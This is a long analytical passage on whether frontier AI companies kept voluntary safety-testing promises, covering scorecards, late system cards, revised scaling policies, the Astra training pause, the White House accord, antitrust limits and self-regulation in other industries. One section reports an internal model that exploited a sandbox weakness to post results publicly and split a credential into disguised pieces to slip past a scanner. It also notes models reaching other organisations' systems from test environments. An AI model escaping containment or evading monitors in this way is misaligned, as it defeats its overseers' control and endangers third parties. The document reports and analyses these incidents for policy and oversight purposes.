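| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. The July group had only two more months to act, so the gap probably arose because the commitments described what those companies already did.

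The overall scores are of little use for judging testing, because only three of the 30 indicators concern red teaming. A company could fail all three and still score 90 per cent. The results were much worse on the two indicators closest to the present dispute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk on the White House list, and only they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. Both did so through their August 2024 agreements with the office that is now CAISI.

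Some of the zeros may be unfair, because the companies had promised to publish proof only under the sixth commitment, and a company that tested carefully in private would score nothing. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or images to watermark. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though its encrypted messaging hides abuse. The two scorers initially agreed 76 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if they had scored at random.

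The study also gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent. Only the lower one can be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 21 per cent. Either score is poor for a commitment meant to stop thieves from stealing a model and removing its safeguards.

Later scorecards measured the quality of safety practices more than whether companies kept their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, had a panel of experts grade eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-. SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with standard practice in risk management and scored none above 35 per cent.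 The institute's grades are expert opinions, and it has a cause to promote, but its ranking broadly matches that of Wang and colleagues, who used a different method.

### Missing system cards and missed deadlines

The best-known lapses all date from 2024 and 2025, before any American law required companies to publish test results.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card (Google's term for a system card) about three weeks later. The company said the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available, but people could already misuse the model during those three weeks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied.

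OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. That explanation is partly persuasive, since OpenAI already had stronger models, but it left OpenAI to decide which models counted as frontier models. The next month, OpenAI added some of GPT-4.1's test results to a public web page.

xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, called it the most intelligent model in the world, and published no system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, which was unusual. A card appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

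xAI also missed a deadline for its safety framework. It published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months. The final version appeared in August 2025, more than three months late. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft met the Seoul deadline with days to spare, while several signatories did not meet it at all. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025.

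Anthropic's lapses were smaller. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of its own scheduled evaluations three days late. The disclosure is to the company's credit, and few outsiders would have found the delay otherwise.

Companies now publish reports on their models more reliably. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a model card and a separate report on its dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card with Grok 4.1 the same month. Under California's SB 53, a three-week delay like Google's earlier one would now risk a fine. The law uses training compute to determine which models it covers, so a company can no longer avoid publishing by deciding that its model is not at the frontier.

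The law's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks led to an early dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "High" cyber capability, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own for long periods, and that this one could not. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes the condition about long-running autonomy in its description of the risk, but not in the list of required safeguards beside it. The watchdog's reading fits the text better, although the wording is loose enough to give OpenAI a case.

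### Did competition shorten the tests?

A company can publish a system card on time even if it rushed the testing. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, compared with months for GPT-4 in 2023. METR, which had about three weeks with o3, also described its evaluation as short.

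OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. Its April 2025 framework splits testing into "scalable evaluations", which run automatically before every covered release, and "deep dives" by human experts, which an internal committee can request. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company relied more on automated evaluations to speed up product development.

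Faster testing is not necessarily worse, because a computer can run thousands of hacking exercises overnight and experts can then concentrate on the surprising results. But automated tests measure what their designers expected, so they can miss a model's new abilities, which are often the dangerous ones. In its framework, OpenAI also promises outside evaluation only when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and when such evaluation is "available and feasible". That is weaker than the White House commitment to external red teaming.

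The government has since lengthened some of these schedules. Officials had a month with GPT-5.6, which is evidence of what the government could demand after the alarm over Mythos but doesn't establish how much time OpenAI would have allowed on its own.

### Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop alone

The strongest voluntary promises were about stopping development and deployment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause both if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI.

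The second version tied required safeguards to specific capabilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon (Anthropic, 2024). The company would test each notably more capable model. If it could not show that the model was well below a capability threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed. It could then train or deploy more capable models only once the required safeguards were in place.

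Anthropic loosened some of these rules as its models improved. In October 2024 it extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. In May 2025 it narrowed its stronger security standard, which no longer had to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the weights. That may be correct, but the timing was awkward, because eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

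The third version, of 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as updated in July, describes the earlier commitment as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite reinforced what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic admits that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

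Anthropic's own commitments are close to the industry recommendations for a model that could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. Anthropic will maintain its existing filters and security, and expects to meet the industry standard. The two differ more at the highest threshold, where AI could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress. There, the industry recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic promises research projects, monitoring, reports and an outside review, but no particular level of safety.

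In place of the old promise, Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

- It is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then delay as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

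If two rivals are close behind, one careful and one careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it has not promised to. The binding part of the policy therefore lapses in a close race with a careless rival, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest. One Chinese developer with weak safeguards and a comparable model could be enough to make it lapse.

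### Is a lone pause pointless?

In its defence, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the ability to study the most advanced models and influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

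The argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will choose whichever capable model has the weakest filters, so taking the best-protected one off the market achieves little. But a model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous in itself, so a company that does not build it removes that danger whatever its rivals do.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose three developers each add two percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophic loss of control, about six in total. If one stops, the total falls to about four, plus whatever risk its absence adds to the other two. Stopping therefore lowers the total unless that added risk is at least two points. It could grow that large over several years, as the careful company lost staff, customers and influence in Washington. A pause of a few weeks would be unlikely to have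 that effect, so the argument against stopping is a much better reason to refuse an indefinite stop than to refuse any pause.

Every developer can also use this argument at the same time, each pointing to the others as its reason to continue, as in the earlier example of two laboratories. Anthropic responds that outsiders should decide which safety arguments are adequate for all the main developers. That fits its support for federal law, but until such a law exists, neither a regulator nor its own policy would make it stop in a close race.

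*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, disputes that the company broke its word. It notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the promise was permanent, but the 2023 text had reserved any substantial loosening for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. Anthropic made the change in February 2026 because it anticipated a problem, before any such emergency had occurred.

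The new policy does add some accountability, and it at least lets readers see when competition has affected a decision. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, it must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and list what Anthropic has done to seek regulation.

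Outside review is less certain. The policy guarantees it only when the trust requests it, or when a report covers a model at the highest threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. In its June framework, Anthropic therefore asked Congress to impose a stricter duty than the company had accepted in its own policy, although its September promise of permanent evaluators narrowed the difference.

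### OpenAI, Google and Meta also left room for rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also find that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

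The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but the reduction could still be large. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 55 per cent and still be more protective. The requirement not to increase overall risk is therefore the important one, and it becomes easier to satisfy once the rival's model is available to everyone. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met these conditions.

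As written, this clause is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite because it applies only after a rival has acted and requires a public admission, which OpenAI does not appear to have made. But another passage lets rivals influence decisions without any announcement. When OpenAI's safety committee judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the protections on competitors' models.

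Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 used similar reasoning. It presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. Meta's framework, published the same month, had a comparable effect because its threshold for stopping development depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. That threshold is harder to reach if another company's model already offers the same help.

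These clauses are in tension with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep tolerable. They do not clearly break it, because each signatory defines what is tolerable and can do so by comparison with its competitors.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition intensified. But it divided its promises between two documents. One is a compliance framework for SB 53 and other laws. The other, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "will remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI (2026) made a similar split in May, when it published a governance framework for legal purposes and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. California will find it harder to enforce a promise to stop that appears only in a voluntary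 document.

### Mythos Preview and the models OpenAI held back

The companies nevertheless showed more restraint in 2026 than in any earlier year, some of it expensive.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, giving up the revenue from a general release for about two months, until Fable 5 arrived. The decision was less of a sacrifice because the partners could repair their software and Anthropic gained a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell. But a company that cared only about beating its rivals to market would have released the model.

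Anthropic held back a model, although its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to. The policy sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattack. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to stop.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described how the company had let some employees use an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In one exercise, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. In another exercise, a scanner blocked it from using a login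 credential, so it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases it missed to be minor. The company restored limited access several weeks before it published its account.

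The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt its own research for safety, since no customer was waiting and no official had asked. It also shows a limit of testing before release. As the company put it, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". But OpenAI had not applied that lesson to all of its work. The Hugging Face incident became public the same month, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools.

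### Did OpenAI halt when its framework told it to?

The next case tested a written promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

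On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its own models over cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

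Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the late stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many other projects involving Astra also remained suspended until they could meet new security rules.

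OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In September the company also planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at launch.

Even so, OpenAI kept its promise only in part. Its framework referred to halting development, but smaller training runs continued, as did Astra work that met the stricter rules. OpenAI could respond that in early August it had not yet confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, only failed to rule it out. By the time *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September, OpenAI had put new requirements in place and, four days earlier, restarted the largest run. In the same announcement, OpenAI relied on its own judgement that Astra was too dangerous for the old safeguards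 and that the new ones were sufficient for release.

It is also unclear how much the framework had to do with the two-week pause. Fortune linked the pause to the written promise, but *Path to Astra* says it followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure the training systems. The company had just broken into another firm's computers, so it had good reasons to pause even without a framework.

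OpenAI was also late on a smaller promise. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced a revision only after Astra had apparently reached that level. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework for doing so.

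According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, then shortly before its first Critical model, the company broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks.

### Why publishing lasted better than stopping

Companies have kept their promises to publish better than their other testing promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety frameworks since 2023, Google DeepMind since 2024, and Meta and xAI since 2025. The gaps in publication in 2025 were embarrassing but mostly short. Publishing takes little effort, and outsiders notice a missing system card on launch day.

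Government testers had little access to models at first, but it grew. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet let Britain's institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to this the previous autumn. In the United States, the number of developers with testing agreements rose from two in 2024 to five by May 2026. Granting access also serves the companies' interests, because they can learn about their models' weaknesses early without being obliged to delay a release, and it may have helped them avoid stricter rules.

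The companies kept their deadlines less reliably than their other promises. xAI published its framework months late, Google published its model card weeks late, and OpenAI revised its framework after the event that the revision was supposed to precede. None of these companies faced consequences beyond bad publicity.

Stopping is expensive, and only the developer knows exactly when its rule applies. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise before it became hard to keep, and OpenAI interpreted a duty to halt as a duty to slow down and add safeguards. In the most striking cases of restraint in 2026, involving Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model, the companies did more than their frameworks clearly required. This suggests that managers will sometimes stop because they are alarmed, whatever they have promised. But outsiders cannot rely on this, because different managers, or the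 same ones with a rival a week from launch, could decide otherwise.

A law would therefore add most by making companies stop after a bad result, since publication and access have largely survived without one.

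## Can rivals hold one another to testing through a joint body or accord?

Without a law, the companies can still try to bind one another. A company that delays a release for testing loses less if its rivals delay too, so a joint promise could partly substitute for a law. Since 2023 the leading developers have formed an industry group, discussed a standards body and signed a pledge at the White House. So far, a company that released an untested model would face little penalty under any of these.

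### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Confino (2023) described it in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* as possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum lists three tasks: identifying good practice and supporting standards, advancing research, and helping organisations share information.

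To join the Forum in 2023, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to help with joint projects, according to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*. The Forum's tasks do not include approving releases or punishing members, so a member that rushed its tests would risk little more than embarrassment.

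The Forum is most useful when its members face a common opponent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that train their models on the outputs of American models. Each company gains from detecting the copying, and none has to accuse a fellow member. Enforcing a testing rule would be harder, because a member that reported a rival's breach might also profit from the delay to that rival's release.

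In the earlier example of two laboratories, a penalty worked reliably only above $300 million. Losing membership would have to cost a company more than that to work as well, and access to threat reports is probably worth much less.

### Talks about a standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis's July proposal. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reported that the talks began before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September.

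In July Kahn described a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar AI standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. But the agreement that President Trump signed in September created no such body. By early December the three companies appeared to have announced no charter, board or starting date for their own organisation, although Hassabis had hoped it would be running before the end of the year.

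The talks also drew a legally significant accusation from Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who said two days before OpenAI's confirmation that the dominant American laboratories were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

The White House pledge came together much faster. Its chief architect was Mark Zuckerberg, who had opposed a fixed review before release seven weeks earlier. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for China's President Xi the previous week. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner and then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support.

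The document has two names. Its own title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The second name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. It runs to fewer than 400 words. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers" that each company promises to put in place:

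1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
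4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Six companies signed the accord, represented by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

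Meta's influence is visible in the text. The board committee's role resembles the one Zuckerberg had given Meta's independent directors in August, but the provision for an external auditor goes further than Meta's earlier policy statements.

Most of the more than 30 lunch guests did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon were the notable holdouts, though their leaders, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, attended. Their reasons are unclear, but a general dislike of voluntary promises is an unlikely explanation, since both companies signed the 2023 White House commitments and the EU's code. Microsoft was drafting its own code, which would bar its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft may have preferred its own text to one that a competitor had drafted in a week.

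### The deadlines

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, and agreed on five. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for its technical controls |
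| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. The companies "will aim to" have the committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards are "internal", which suggests each company will write its own. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

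### What the accord leaves out

If the companies take the first layer seriously, they will have to measure their models' abilities during training, so some testing will happen before release. But no layer requires a company to wait for the result before releasing a model. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December and launches a new model on 15 January would keep its promise even if the auditor had not yet seen the model, and its directors might first discuss the controls two weeks after customers began using it.

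The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". This is mainly a procedural audit, because the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A good evaluator might well ask whether the controls are strong enough, but the text does not require it.

The accord gives nobody outside the company a right to the result. The auditor reports to the board committee, and nothing has to be published. Even Google's near-term plan, the least demanding of the three company proposals, would send the audit report to an outside regulator. Anthropic's framework would have the evaluator publish its review.

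The accord also sets no qualifications for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from an accreditation rule, but the question is a good one because a company could hire an auditor that depends on it for other business. OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act would both have the Commerce Department approve the most important assessors.

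The accord sets no penalty for missing a date. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke it, but also said that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). American law supports his second point, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. A company could therefore face legal action for falsely announcing that it had hired an auditor, though probably not for admitting that it was late.

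Under the text of the deal, no company sees another's results. Musk reportedly described it as the executives "grading each other's homework", but that better fits his own plan for peer review.

Still, the accord has some merits. It covers training, and its ban on models breaking into other systems addresses the kind of accident that a check at release would miss. It should bring external auditors into all six companies a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but lists questions it leaves open.

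It is unclear how much the accord will change inside the companies. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place, and existing controls had not prevented the Hugging Face breach. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about security months before that incident, while executives pressed for faster testing. The second layer calls for an internal team with enough authority to get problems fixed, but whether it has that authority depends on the same executives.

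Amodei called the accord "a start", and on the day of the signing he told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The SI Force has since taken on some of that role, but it deals with the companies as a partner and has no statute to enforce.

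### When is a joint delay illegal?

The companies could write a stronger agreement, but competition law limits what they can put in it. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed that none of them would release a new model before June, customers would wait longer for better products, and no company could win business by being first. A court might treat this like an agreement to limit output and rule it illegal without studying its effects in detail.

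A 1969 antitrust case is an uncomfortable precedent for an accord on testing. The Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, and alleged that they had agreed to hold back particular devices until a set date. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies would be delaying a product for the sake of safety, whereas the carmakers had allegedly delayed a safeguard, but both agreements suppress competition over when a technology reaches the market.

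A good motive might not protect developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. In its view, Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not substitute its own judgement.

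A testing standard is easier to defend because each company still chooses its own launch date. If a model must withstand a certain set of attacks, a company with strong filters might pass in 20 days and launch at once, while a competitor might need 90. The companies would still compete, partly over who could make a model safe sooner. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards organisation can face if it follows open and balanced procedures and notifies the government, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

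The legal risk to a standard depends on who controls it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a steel conduit maker that had helped pack a meeting with new voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. In 1961 the Court allowed a heater manufacturer to sue a gas industry association that had denied its heater a seal of approval. Gas companies had refused to supply fuel for the heater. If a body run by three AI companies failed a Cohere model, it could expect a similar suit. Gomez's word "cartel" therefore describes a practical problem, which giving outsiders seats on the body would help address.

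The companies have asked for help but have not yet proposed detailed wording. In 2023 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination were lawful. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei sought government help with the speed limits he proposed, citing antitrust concerns. Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, which holds for anything a company does alone.

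Trump's signature on the accord does not protect the companies from antitrust suits. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it or approved. The SI Force's vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, so the companies can at least find out how one federal enforcer sees their plans. But state governments and competitors can also sue, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses.

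The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial emergencies, offers stronger protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has set up by a prescribed procedure. Federal officials used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also place a standards body under close federal supervision, as it did with the stockbrokers' regulator. Courts have largely shielded that regulator's supervised rules from antitrust claims. In the meantime, the companies can lawfully lobby Congress together for a compulsory delay, even though they could not lawfully agree on one among themselves.

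### What happened in other industries?

After a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association required its members to pledge to follow codes on pollution and safety, under a programme called Responsible Care. The pledge carried few penalties, and in the early years no outsider checked whether members kept it.

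Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked. They compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they were slower. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later followed plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

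A likely explanation is that members shared a better reputation whether or not they had earned it. The association later required outside certification, which suggests that it recognised this weakness. Companies in the AI accord could benefit in the same way, because all six get credit for audits whose findings nobody else will see.

A joint body has worked in nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The reports are confidential, but the chief executives learn one another's grades. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributed much of INPO's influence to this peer pressure. Every operator knew that another accident anywhere could shut down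 the whole industry.

Insurance and regulation reinforced the peer pressure among nuclear operators. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission found operators asleep on duty and closed the plant, and the company's leadership changed soon afterwards.

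Unplanned shutdowns fell sharply across the industry in the 1980s and 1990s. The decline can't be credited to INPO alone, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and the commission also both missed a large hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers found in 2002.

As with the operators, a disaster at one AI company would hurt the rest. But most utilities in INPO's early years had regional monopolies and lost no customers by helping a neighbour, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. AI companies also lack a comparable insurer, though that might change if courts make developers pay for accidents. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach and that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

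FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator and the model for Google's and Hassabis's plans, has much more power than INPO. Nearly every firm that deals in shares for the public must belong to it, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

Its results are mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) studied those public records and found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a history of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another in the industry within a year, even though employers could see their records.

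Critics fault FINRA for depending on its members. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over investors. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. An analysis cited by Kahn identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify; it was done by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in investor lawsuits. Courts have also limited what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI standards body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably need similar government review.

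The electricity grid offers a precedent for moving from voluntary to mandatory standards, a step Hassabis leaves vague. American power companies followed voluntary reliability standards until August 2003, when a blackout cut off some 50 million people and investigators found that companies had broken several of them. The blackout led Congress in 2005 to let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approve and enforce the industry body's standards, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Kahn's readers that AI needs a similar move, with "a clear and precise roadmap" from a voluntary to a mandatory system.

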